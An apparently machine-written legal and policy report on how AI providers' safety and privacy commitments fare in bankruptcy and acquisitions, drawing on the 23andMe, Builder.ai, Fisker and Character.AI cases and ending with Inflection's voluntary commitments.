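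Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy counts as a breach and leaves the customer with a claim for damages, according to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Agrees to Address Uncertainty About Trademark Licenses in Bankruptcy Cases*. If the insurer pays $20,000 a month and its contract caps claims at 12 months' fees, it could claim at most $240,000. If ordinary creditors receive five cents on the dollar, it would get at most $12,000, probably long after it had paid for a replacement.

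In a section 363 sale, the buyer chooses which assets and contracts to take, and the court can let it take the assets free of earlier claims. *The New Distressed Asset*, a guide to AI bankruptcies by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that this protection covers the seller's past acts but not the buyer's own later use of a model. The guide makes this point about copyright, but the same reasoning should apply to safety. If the assistant failed a member in March and the sale closed in June, any claim against the provider would normally stay with the bankrupt company. If the buyer ran the same faulty model in July, it would be responsible for what happened then.

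| Stage | Promise in a contract | Public policy | Regulator's order or legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Still exists, but the customer can't sue over a past breach | Stays on the website | Regulator can enforce it but not collect fines |
| Operating in Chapter 11 | Provider may fall short while it decides what to keep | Managers can probably change it without asking the court | State law still applies |
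| Decision on contracts | Provider keeps or rejects the whole contract | No decision needed, because it is not normally a contract | Provider can't reject a law |
| Section 363 sale | Passes if the buyer takes the contract | Passes if the buyer agrees to adopt it | Buyer has its own duties under the law. An old order may not name it |
| Liquidation | Becomes a claim for money | Nobody is left to carry it out | Duties tied to running a service usually end with the service |

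### Why a licence may not keep a hosted model running

Section 365(n) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, enacted in 1988, protects customers who hold a licence to a bankrupt company's intellectual property. If the company rejects the licence, the customer can treat it as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights and go on paying royalties. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) says the customer can also keep its rights under a supplementary agreement, which should include escrow.

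The customer keeps the rights it had just before the filing. According to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, it has no right to later improvements and can no longer enforce the company's other promises to do things for it. Under the wording in Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), the customer can enforce an exclusivity clause but has no other right to "specific performance", a court order to carry out the contract.

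That exclusion is the main problem for anyone who rents a model. After rejection, a customer with a licensed copy of the weights could keep running them, though without fixes or updated filters. A customer that only sends requests to the provider's computers needs the provider to keep running the model, and section 365(n) doesn't require it to. The insurer could argue that its contract includes a licence to use the model, but even if a judge agreed, the insurer couldn't use the model once the provider stopped running it.

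The insurer may not have the right kind of licence. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (*ABI Journal*, February 2026), Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues distinguish companies that possess a fine-tuned model from those that use one through an API, which have only a contractual right of access. The article covers bankrupt users of AI and expressly excludes bankrupt model developers, but the distinction also applies to a provider's solvent customers.

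The same body of law creates a different risk for an insurer that buys its assistant from a small vendor. If the vendor goes bankrupt, it may want to keep its licence from the model's provider and transfer it to a buyer. Courts have held that a company can't transfer some non-exclusive licences of intellectual property without the owner's consent. Courts in Delaware and California, among other places, don't let a bankrupt company keep such a licence without consent, even if it doesn't plan to transfer it. Courts in Massachusetts and Texas let the company keep the licence if it doesn't plan a transfer. The provider could therefore have a veto over whether the vendor's assistant survives. The insurer should ask the vendor whether its contract with the provider allows a transfer in bankruptcy.

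### The consumer privacy ombudsman

Bankruptcy law gives special treatment to one kind of public promise, a company's privacy policy. Toysmart, an online toy retailer that failed in 2000, tried to sell its customers' details, including children's birthdays, after promising never to do so. The FTC sued and then settled, allowing a sale on conditions. Congress responded in 2005 by creating the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reports to the court when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. A judge can also appoint one when the sale would comply with the policy.

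The consumer privacy ombudsman cannot veto a sale of customer data. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* argues that the role has largely failed, because the ombudsman's fees reduce what creditors receive and because many reports repeat standard summaries of privacy law. The ombudsman for General Motors, for example, reused parts of a report on Chrysler from about a month earlier. In cases from 2005 to mid-2020, the median ombudsman earned about $14,000 and spent about 30 hours on the job, which is little time to understand a shop's customer list and would be even less adequate for an AI company's training data.

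Even a strong recommendation may fail if the buyer can threaten to abandon the deal. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, its ombudsman proposed that Barnes & Noble get customers' consent before receiving certain data. Barnes & Noble replied that most people would never answer the request and that the proposals "would destroy the value of the transaction".

An ombudsman in an AI provider's bankruptcy might examine who would receive the conversations of the insurer's members. The role does not cover whether the buyer will keep the self-harm filter, continue the monitoring or give notice before changing the model. A sale that breaks the provider's safety policy does not trigger an equivalent report.

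### The sale of 23andMe

When 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, it held the genetic data of about 13 million customers and faced large liabilities from a hack that had exposed about seven million of them. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business back, then offered $305 million and won a final round. By the June hearing, 1.9 million people had deleted their accounts.

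More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to 23andMe's proposed sale. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) sets out their joint argument that 23andMe could not transfer anyone's genetic data without that person's express, informed consent. The states relied on common law, their genetic-privacy statutes and the company's duty to obey state law while operating. They also warned that a buyer could adopt the existing privacy policy and later change it without the court or customers having any say. Most states settled or stopped opposing the sale, leaving California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah as objectors.

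The company replied that bankruptcy law overrode the states' rules because its own privacy policy allowed a sale. The judge rejected that argument. Bankruptcy does not generally free a seller from laws restricting who may receive an asset, and the judge gave firearms, human organs and endangered species as examples of such assets. By the same reasoning, if a state restricted the transfer of a dangerous AI model, a bankrupt provider would probably have to comply.

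But 23andMe had restructured the deal so that the states' consent rules did not apply. It would first move the business, with the data, into a new subsidiary it owned, and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The judge held that the statutes were not meant to control transfers of data within a corporate family that allowed the same business to continue. The second step was a change in the subsidiary's ownership, and the statutes did not regulate such changes. If the states had blocked this route, the company could have reached the same result through a reorganisation plan, at an estimated extra cost of $20 million. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025.

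The privacy promises passed to the buyer, TTAM, mainly because it agreed to take them on. TTAM adopted the privacy policy in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and promised that customers could always delete their data and opt out of research. It also accepted limits on reselling the business, agreed not to share personal information with insurance companies, and planned to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days. Those extra protections applied only to the deal the judge approved and would have disappeared under the reorganisation plan.

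The ombudsman had wanted more, including separate consent from every customer and a binding promise not to use the data against customers' interests. The judge declined to impose either. Consent would add cost without changing much, since customers would deal with the same staff and policies, and the company could avoid the requirement by using the other route. The promise raised questions about who would decide what it required, who could enforce it, and where. Anyone who wants a buyer to keep a model "safe" would have to answer the same questions. A promise to run a named filter until a given date is much easier to enforce than a promise to act in users' interests.

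The ruling also shows how little weight informal statements carry. The ombudsman wanted the court to consider everything 23andMe had told customers about privacy, including on its website and blog. For the purpose of the sale rules, the judge counted only the formal policy in force on the day of the filing. That policy mattered because Congress had written privacy policies into the statute, so a provider's blog post about safety would carry even less weight.

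An insurer that wants a buyer to keep a safety promise should therefore ask for it before the sale hearing, while the seller and buyer still want to resolve objections. In the 23andMe case, the hearing came nearly a month after the first auction result, and objections were due a week before the hearing. The judge noted that other cases allow only a few days. The insurer should also take its concerns to its state's attorney general, because forty-two attorneys general have more influence than one customer, as the Character.AI sale showed.

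### What liquidation did to Builder.ai's customers

23andMe's buyer wanted a working business and offered jobs to all its staff. Builder.ai, which sold app development that it advertised as powered by AI, went the other way. Its parent entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. (Morgan Lewis lists the case as Engineer.ai Corp., filed on 2 June, while Chafetz and colleagues give Builder.ai Global Inc., 15 June and a different case number, so anyone looking for the court file should check both.)

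Neither article gives the number of Builder.ai customers who lost their apps, code or money. Chapter 7 largely determined what customers could expect. A trustee's job is to turn assets into cash, and the trustee needs the court's permission to run the business even for a limited period. Nobody had to finish a half-built app, and a customer that had paid in advance for one would normally have an unsecured claim for a refund. A customer whose finished app ran on servers that Builder.ai paid for had to move it before the payments stopped, which was possible only if the customer could obtain the code.

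The case also involved allegations of "AI-washing", or presenting human work as AI. Chafetz and colleagues cite an August 2025 article that questioned whether programmers had been completing the tasks by hand. If they had, the service depended on people who lost their jobs, and a trustee could not have sold a model that reproduced it. Customers' earlier tests would have measured the programmers' work. An insurer buying from a young company could ask to see the system process the insurer's own test cases overnight at full volume, which would be hard for a hidden team to fake.

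If the whole business is sold, a deployer gains time but may lose the benefit of the provider's old promises. A sale depends on financing, and Chafetz and colleagues expect some AI companies to struggle to finance Chapter 11, because lenders want collateral and it may be unclear what the company owns. The company's model may also depend on licensed training data. Spencer Fane warns that courts have not decided whether a model remains usable if the owners of that data cancel their licences. A buyer worried about this might retire the model soon after the sale, or not bid at all.

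### Hazardous property and car recalls

US law sometimes puts safety ahead of creditors. A trustee can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the trustee of a waste-oil company tried to abandon a site contaminated with toxic oil. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

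Lower courts have often read *Midlantic* narrowly and required an imminent danger. To use it against an AI provider's trustee, a state would need a law aimed at a specific hazard. If such a law existed, a model known to give working instructions for a weapon might qualify. A model that misses 10% of at-risk members instead of 5% almost certainly would not, since no law sets the acceptable rate. *Midlantic* also concerns abandonment, and a trustee is more likely to sell valuable weights than to abandon them. Loss-making monitoring systems and old servers full of conversations are more likely to be abandoned.

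Carmakers have a much more specific duty under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. Filing for bankruptcy does not cancel a manufacturer's obligation to notify owners of safety defects and repair them. Congress passed the rule in 2012 for Chapter 11 and extended it to Chapter 7 in 2015. The law treats the recall obligation as a claim of the US government and gives it priority, even though government claims do not generally get that priority in bankruptcy cases.

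The electric-car company Fisker tested the rule after filing for bankruptcy in June 2024. Its only model, the Ocean, had five recalls in the United States. Three needed software and two needed new parts. Fisker said it would supply the parts but owners would pay for the labour, then said it would pay for everything, then changed its position again. Kelley Blue Book pointed out that the company might be legally responsible for free repairs but unable to provide them.

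The Justice Department objected to Fisker's plan to make owners pay for recall labour because the law does not distinguish between parts and labour. The car-safety regulator, NHTSA, added that it might have a priority claim, according to Carscoops' *Fisker Wants Owners To Pay Recall Labor, DOJ Says No Way*. *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules* (Dnistran, 2024) reports that the final plan made Fisker's estate pay for both. The regulator did not need a ruling on its priority claim, so the case shows that the law can give a regulator bargaining power.

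The cars also needed a cloud service. Bloomberg Law (2024) reported that American Lease, which was buying about 3,000 unsold Oceans for $46 million, had agreed to pay $500,000 a year for five years to keep the service online. The owners' association said it had secured control of the car's core software and diagnostic tool.

| Recall | Repair | Cars affected | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of drive power | Software | 6,864 | 51% at the end of 2024, 100% by autumn 2025 |
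| Reduced regenerative braking | Software | 7,745 | 45% at the end of 2024, 100% at the end of 2025 |
| Sticking door handles | Inspection and new parts | 8,204 | About 60% |
| Water pump failure | New part | 7,545 | About 60% |

The software figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V623* (2026). The other figures come from two pages based on the regulator's data, *Door handles can stick and fail to open* and *Water pump failure can cause loss of drive power*. Bankruptcy may not explain the gap, since solvent carmakers also often leave many recalled cars unrepaired because owners don't bring them in. The software results are still encouraging for AI, because they show a bankrupt company finishing two safety updates on every affected car. The law required the updates, someone paid for the servers, and people who could do the work remained.

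### What a recall law for AI would need

An AI law would first need to define a clear duty. A car recall concerns an identified defect with a known remedy, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI law would have to specify what must continue, such as running existing safety filters, fixing a reported bypass, warning deployers about a dangerous fault and keeping incident records. It would also need an end date, because a duty to keep every model safe indefinitely would deter buyers, and a failed company couldn't perform it.

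The duty would also need a rank among the claims on the provider's assets. Suppose a failed provider's assets sell for $20 million. A lender with rights over all of them takes $15 million and the insolvency case costs $2 million, leaving $3 million for other creditors, who are owed $60 million. They get five cents on the dollar. If six months of filters and incident staff cost $1 million and that sum is an ordinary claim among the $60 million, only $50,000 of it is paid. If it ranks ahead of the others, it is paid in full, and the other creditors get about 3.4 cents on the dollar.

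But if the lender were owed $18 million, nothing would be left for the priority claim, so a law that relied on priority alone would fail in the worst insolvencies. Money set aside in advance, like the guarantee that ICANN requires from VeriSign, would be more dependable. But it would add a yearly cost for every provider, including those that never fail, and the burden would be heaviest for small companies. A reserve that rose with the number of people using a provider's models would reduce that burden.

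Finally, someone must be able to make the repair. A mechanic can replace a water pump after Fisker's engineers have gone, but only someone with access to a hosted model and its filters can change them. The law would need to let a regulator appoint an operator and give it that access, because otherwise a deployer could have a first-ranking claim to a repair that nobody could make.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

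When a company enters administration in Britain, as 2e2 did, creditors must pause their claims, much as in the United States, and the administrators can sell the business quickly. British law has no equivalent of section 365(n), so an insurer in Britain would have to rely on its contract and any escrow agreement. British law also offers less protection against abandonment. A liquidator can disclaim burdensome property, and in *Re Celtic Extraction* (1999) the Court of Appeal let liquidators in England disclaim waste-management licences and the duties attached to them.

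Each EU country has its own insolvency law, and an EU regulation determines which country's courts take the main case. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies to both buyer and seller. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that a US bankruptcy sale under section 363 may not override the GDPR, so someone who buys European users' conversations to train a new model could face enforcement even if a US judge approved the sale. These rules, like those in the United States, don't preserve a voluntary promise about how a model behaves.

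### Who guards the weights

A trustee has a commercial reason to protect a closed model's weights, because they are worth more if nobody else has them. But theft is hard to notice because copying leaves the original in place. A one-terabyte model would take under 15 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit connection. The staff who would spot the copying may be the first to leave, and the trustee has to pay them from the same limited funds that cover every other cost of the case.

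The sale process also creates risks. Seven bidders took part in 23andMe's first auction. If that many companies wanted to examine a model, the trustee could let them send test requests to a copy under the trustee's control and give the weights only to the winner. Spencer Fane advises trustees to look for value in staff messages, code repositories and records of human feedback, which AI developers want as training data. Those archives may also describe unfixed ways to bypass the model's filters. The trustee should have a safety specialist review the archives before any bidder sees them, just as lawyers check for privileged material.

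The highest bidder may also be unable to keep the model secure. Export controls and other laws on transfers would still apply, as the 23andMe ruling suggests, but no general US law requires the buyer of a powerful model to be able to protect it. The judge in that case said that a company's refusal to consider privacy could at some point show a lack of sound business judgment, which would give a court grounds to refuse a sale. Someone could make the same argument about a plainly reckless sale of weights. If a trustee wanted to delete the weights for safety reasons, creditors would object because the weights might be the company's most valuable asset.

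Courts often approve urgent spending in the first days of a Chapter 11 case, so that staff get paid and the business stays open. A provider or regulator could ask for a security order at the same hearing. The order would name the person responsible for the weights, require two people to approve any access, and list every copy, including those held by cloud companies. It would also set aside enough money to keep the security staff until the sale closes. The buyer would then have to confirm that it had received the weights, and the trustee would have to show that it had deleted the remaining copies.

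## The Character.AI bankruptcy, step by step

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Within eight weeks it had chosen two buyers and was waiting for a judge to approve them. People use the app to talk to AI characters, many of them made by other users. The company ran the characters on its own models and dealt with the public directly, so it was both provider and deployer. According to the states that opposed its plans, the app had more than 20 million monthly users, and by March 2025 it had 21.6 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to people who had given an age under 18.

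The company blamed high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

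### Safety commitments on the day of the filing

The main protection for children was a rule the company set for itself in 2025, which stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that earlier in 2026 the company announced it would direct users to help when they mentioned suicide or self-harm and would monitor conversations more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states said in a court filing that the under-18 rule was voluntary and that a buyer could drop it at any time. They added that it worked only for minors the company had correctly identified and did not cover a feature called Stories.

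Families' lawsuits had led to settlements but no public safety terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the company agreed to settle Megan Garcia's case over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. It also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas on terms that were not public, according to KEYT. If any settlement set rules for how the company ran the app, users could not know whether a buyer was following them. The company said it would keep expanding its teen-safety measures, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, but such a general promise would be hard to enforce.

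Two state actions were pending when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Kentucky had sued on 8 January, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first chatbot-harm case by a state. The state sought damages and court-ordered changes to the company's practices, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. Pennsylvania's medical board had brought an action in May over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. Other states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached agreement, so they had no signed settlement that they could ask a buyer to take over.

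The company's privacy policy also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But Bot Mutiny points out that the policy said the company might transfer users' data. The company could therefore argue that handing the chats to a new owner along with the app was not a sale of personal information. On the day of the filing, the company's post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) assured users that the policy still applied and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

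### From Disney's bid to the auction

The dates below come mainly from the court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) and from the list of court filings in Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October | The company files for Chapter 11 and says it will close the app if no suitable buyer appears |
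| 13 October | Disney agrees to pay $20 million for a licence and certain claims, and the company proposes rules for the sale |
| 14 October | 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer |
| 23 October | States object to the proposed sale rules |
| 4 November | The court approves the rules |
| 5 November | The company files a form contract for bidders who want the app |
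| 14 November | The company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the app, at $10 million |
| 16 November | The company files the signed contract with that bidder |
| 18 November | A consumer privacy ombudsman takes up the case |
| 20 November | 42 attorneys general object to the sale of the app |
| 24 November | The judge approves the opening bidder after the company names its backer |
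| 1 December | Auction |
| 7 and 8 December | Court hearing on both sales |

Disney and the company had signed a services agreement on 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. Disney's $20 million bid was for certain legal claims the company held and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. It did not include the app or users' chats. If nobody else had made an acceptable bid, the app would have closed, and the company's safety rules would have ended with it.

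Disney was the opening bidder, or "stalking horse", whose signed offer sets a minimum for the auction. It would receive $700,000 if it lost, and a rival had to offer at least $21.7 million. In *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026), the states argue that bids as low as $15.2 million could have left more money for creditors, but the minimum ruled them out. *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026) reports their complaint that Disney would keep the company's former chief executive and other staff even if it lost the auction. By 28 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia supported the objection. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge indicated two days later that he would overrule it, and that the fee and the minimum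 bid stayed.

The rules allowed a separate opening bidder for everything Disney did not want. The company filed a 48-page form contract for that sale, with blanks for the price and the list of assets. The buyer would take the assets "as is", and a state investigation would not count as a serious problem under the contract. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the form had none of the states' nine conditions.

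### The hidden bidder

Smirks and Pangs became a Delaware company on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it the next day. Its contract named no parent company or investors. It also allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

On 19 November, Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and make it less competitive in AI. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the request. The judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The company then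 named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Octave manages the venture fund that wholly owns the buyer.

A regulator needs the buyer's name to check its record, but the name alone does not show whether the buyer can run a chatbot safely. According to the states, Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without telling the court, the states or users.

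Character.AI filed the signed 60-page contract on 16 November, and anyone who wanted to object to the choice of bidder had until 9 pm on 18 November. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Rijo shows that the signed contract, unlike the form, included statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with attorneys general. But Character.AI made these statements to the buyer, and they expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale.

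The contract also required a court order that let the chats be transferred without anyone's further consent, cleared the buyer of liability for conversations before the sale, and imposed no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted. If the judge added a safety condition that Smirks and Pangs disliked, the buyer could presumably refuse to complete the purchase. That would put the judge in a difficult position, since the app might close without the sale.

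### The nine conditions

The states had published their conditions a month before this contract, so the company and the bidder had time to include them. The table compares those conditions with the signed contract and with the terms the company announced after the auction.

| Condition for any buyer | Signed contract, 16 November | Announced terms, 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters | Seller's statement on age checks, which lapses at closing | None |
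| Limits on minors' open-ended chats | Seller's statement on minors, which lapses at closing | Existing under-18 accounts stay out. No rule for new ones |
| Removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers | No duty on the buyer | None |
| Safeguards for users in crisis | No duty on the buyer | General statement about safety standards |
| A privacy programme | No duty on the buyer | General statement about privacy standards |
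| Advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices | No duty on the buyer | None |
| No training on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to | Seller's statement on consent, which lapses at closing | Under-18s' chats stay out. No limit for adults' chats |
| A chance for all users to delete their data before a sale | No duty on the buyer | No new term, though users could already delete their accounts |
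| An end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human | No duty on the buyer | None |

None of the nine conditions is fully met. The deletion condition comes closest, because users have been able to delete their accounts throughout the case. But the company announced the sale on its blog, which someone who stopped using the app in 2024 is unlikely to have read.

The condition on fake professionals would have been among the easiest to put in a contract, since a buyer can search for characters that call themselves doctors and remove them. Jones quotes one "therapist" character telling testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company had no policy promising this, but a distressed user could easily have believed the character.

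### The result of the auction

Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand, the website and the AI models. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the price as over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney won its licence and claims for $20 million. Immersive Holdings LLC will have the right to buy the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

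The most important change since November is that, according to the December announcement, no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs "under the terms of the transaction". The states had asked for children's chats to stay out of any sale, so they got part of what they wanted, although the company did not say their objection was the reason. The exclusion evidently did not deter bidders, since the winner's cash offer was more than double the $10 million it had bid when the accounts were included.

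Because the company describes the exclusion as a term of the deal, it should bind both sides if the court approves the sale. How many children it protects depends on how the company decides who is under 18. The states believe that the company classed many children as adults because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. About 19.5 million of the US accounts were not registered to minors. If children had opened 5% of those, 975,000 children's accounts would still go to the buyer. The announced wording also seems to leave out users who have since turned 18, because they no longer have under-18 accounts. The states had asked the court to protect any chat that a user wrote as a minor.

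The buyer's commitment to safety is much weaker. According to the press release, Smirks and Pangs intends to maintain Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards". The statement names no filter, age check or crisis procedure, and doesn't specify how long the standards will last. The states dispute that the old standards were high. A regulator might use the statement in a deception case if the buyer cut protections soon after the sale, but would first have to show what it promised.

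Keeping the standards will also require staff. Under the November contract, the only employee Smirks and Pangs had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, while Disney planned to hire most of the company's workforce. The sale includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, so the buyer should be able to keep the models running. But staff who know why a filter exists, or how to handle a flagged conversation, could leave for Disney. The buyer can recruit its own safety staff, but the court could ask how many it will have on the first day.

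### The case for and against the sale

The company argues that the sale keeps the service going for its users. It denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says that information moves with the app so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Closing the app would be a real loss for adult users who want to keep talking to a familiar character, and creditors would probably receive less. But as of November, nothing in the contract held the buyer to this purpose, and Hong found no restriction on how the buyer could use or transfer the information after the sale closed.

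Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the states cited state privacy laws and a federal law against sharing the personal information of children under 13 without verified parental permission. They also argued that the company could not transfer the app without the safeguards that consumer-protection and chatbot laws require. They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder and deny it the $350,000 it would receive if another bidder won. At the least, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions that protect users. Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the coalition had separately objected to Disney's licence.

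They are strongly concerned about resale because users discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and each chat is linked to a profile and an IP address. The records also include risk scores for users the company had flagged. A careful operator may need those scores to recognise people in danger, but a reseller could use them to find vulnerable people. A rule limiting the scores to safety work inside the app would prevent this misuse and place little burden on a legitimate buyer.

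Jones wanted the judge to pause the sale altogether. Leaving out children's chats does not remove what the company's models may have learned from them, and the models are part of the sale. The company says in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Kentucky alleges that it used children's personal disclosures without proper consent. Jones points to earlier cases in which the FTC ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with information collected from children under 13 through the Kurbo programme. In their November filing, the states also cite such cases and ask the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data.

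At the company's reported losses, each month of a pause would use up $8 million to $9 million, about a third of the cash in the winning bid. The money might run out before anyone finished examining the models. Destroying the models would also have a safety drawback, because the buyer would have to run every character on a different model and test the app again.

A shorter inquiry looks more practical. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Before the sale closes, an independent expert could check those records for the models being sold. If the records showed that a model was trained on children's chats without consent, the judge could exclude that model from the sale or give the buyer a deadline to replace it.

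The ombudsman, Lucy L. Thomson, is the obvious person to raise these questions, but she had only 13 days between her appointment and the auction, and 19 before the hearing. 23andMe's buyer had agreed to adopt the old privacy policy, but the signed contract for Character.AI did not require this. The judge could still ask Smirks and Pangs to accept the policy, a limit on resale and some of the nine conditions as part of the court order. Smirks and Pangs has publicly committed to high standards, so it would be awkward for the company to refuse.

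The court has not yet ruled. If the judge approves the sales, the company expects to complete them on or about 31 December. Bot Mutiny reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January. Where those laws cover the app, they will apply to its new owner whether or not the sale contract includes safety terms.

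## What a buyer takes on when it acquires a provider

The Character.AI sale needs a judge's approval, but most AI acquisitions do not. A solvent seller and its buyer negotiate in private, and customers usually learn about the deal from the news. What happens to the seller's safety commitments depends first on whether the buyer is paying for the whole company, selected assets, or a licence plus the people who built the technology.

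### Three forms of deal

If the buyer purchases a provider's shares, the provider remains the same legal person, so its contracts, debts and settlements stay in force. Similarly, in a merger, the surviving company takes over the other's obligations. But the new owner also gains the old management's power to rewrite public policies. For example, OpenAI agreed to buy the whole company behind the testing tool Promptfoo, so it will be able to drop the founders' promise to support other companies' models.

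In an asset purchase, as in a section 363 sale, the buyer chooses which assets and contracts to take. Under the general rule in US states, it does not inherit the seller's other obligations unless it agrees to. Courts make exceptions when the sale is really a merger, when the buyer is the same business under a new name, or when the seller is trying to cheat its creditors. An insurer's contract could therefore move to the buyer along with the models, while a public promise to preserve old models stayed with the seller, which could no longer keep it.

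In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays to use the technology and hires the staff, and the old company continues without them. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, hired its two founders and part of its research team, and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept the app and its users and remained responsible for every promise it had made to them, but it lost many of the people who knew how its models worked. Disney's bid in the bankruptcy was also for a licence and most of the remaining staff.

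| | Whole company | Selected assets | Licence and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts | Continue | Move only if the buyer takes them | Stay with the old company |
| Public safety policies | Stay until the new owner changes them | Lapse in practice unless the buyer adopts them | Stay with the old company |
| Settlements and regulators' orders | Continue | Reach the buyer if they name successors or it accepts them | Stay with the old company |
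| Staff who know the filters | Keep their jobs at first | Buyer chooses whom to hire | Many leave at once |

This form of deal did not protect Google from being sued. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI over her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against Google proceed. Google joined the settlement the following January. But the lawsuit concerned Google's alleged part in creating the product, and it gave Character.AI's users no way to make Google keep Character.AI's promises.

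### Inflection's promises after its staff left

In the first of these deals, in March 2024, Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence, to Inflection, the maker of a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Eight months earlier, Inflection had been one of the first seven companies to make safety commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what each model could and could not do.

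After the November 2024 election, an Inflection spokesperson told reporters that the company's commitments remained in place, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection had also signed a second set of commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its staff left. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists it among the companies that made these promises to the British and South Korean governments.

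The public evidence that Inflection kept its promises is thin. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Inflection met 11 of the 30, or 36.7%. The average across 16 companies was 53%, and each of the other six original signatories met at least 20. Inflection scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. It was also the only one of the original seven that did not reply when *MIT Technology Review* asked about progress in the summer of 2024.

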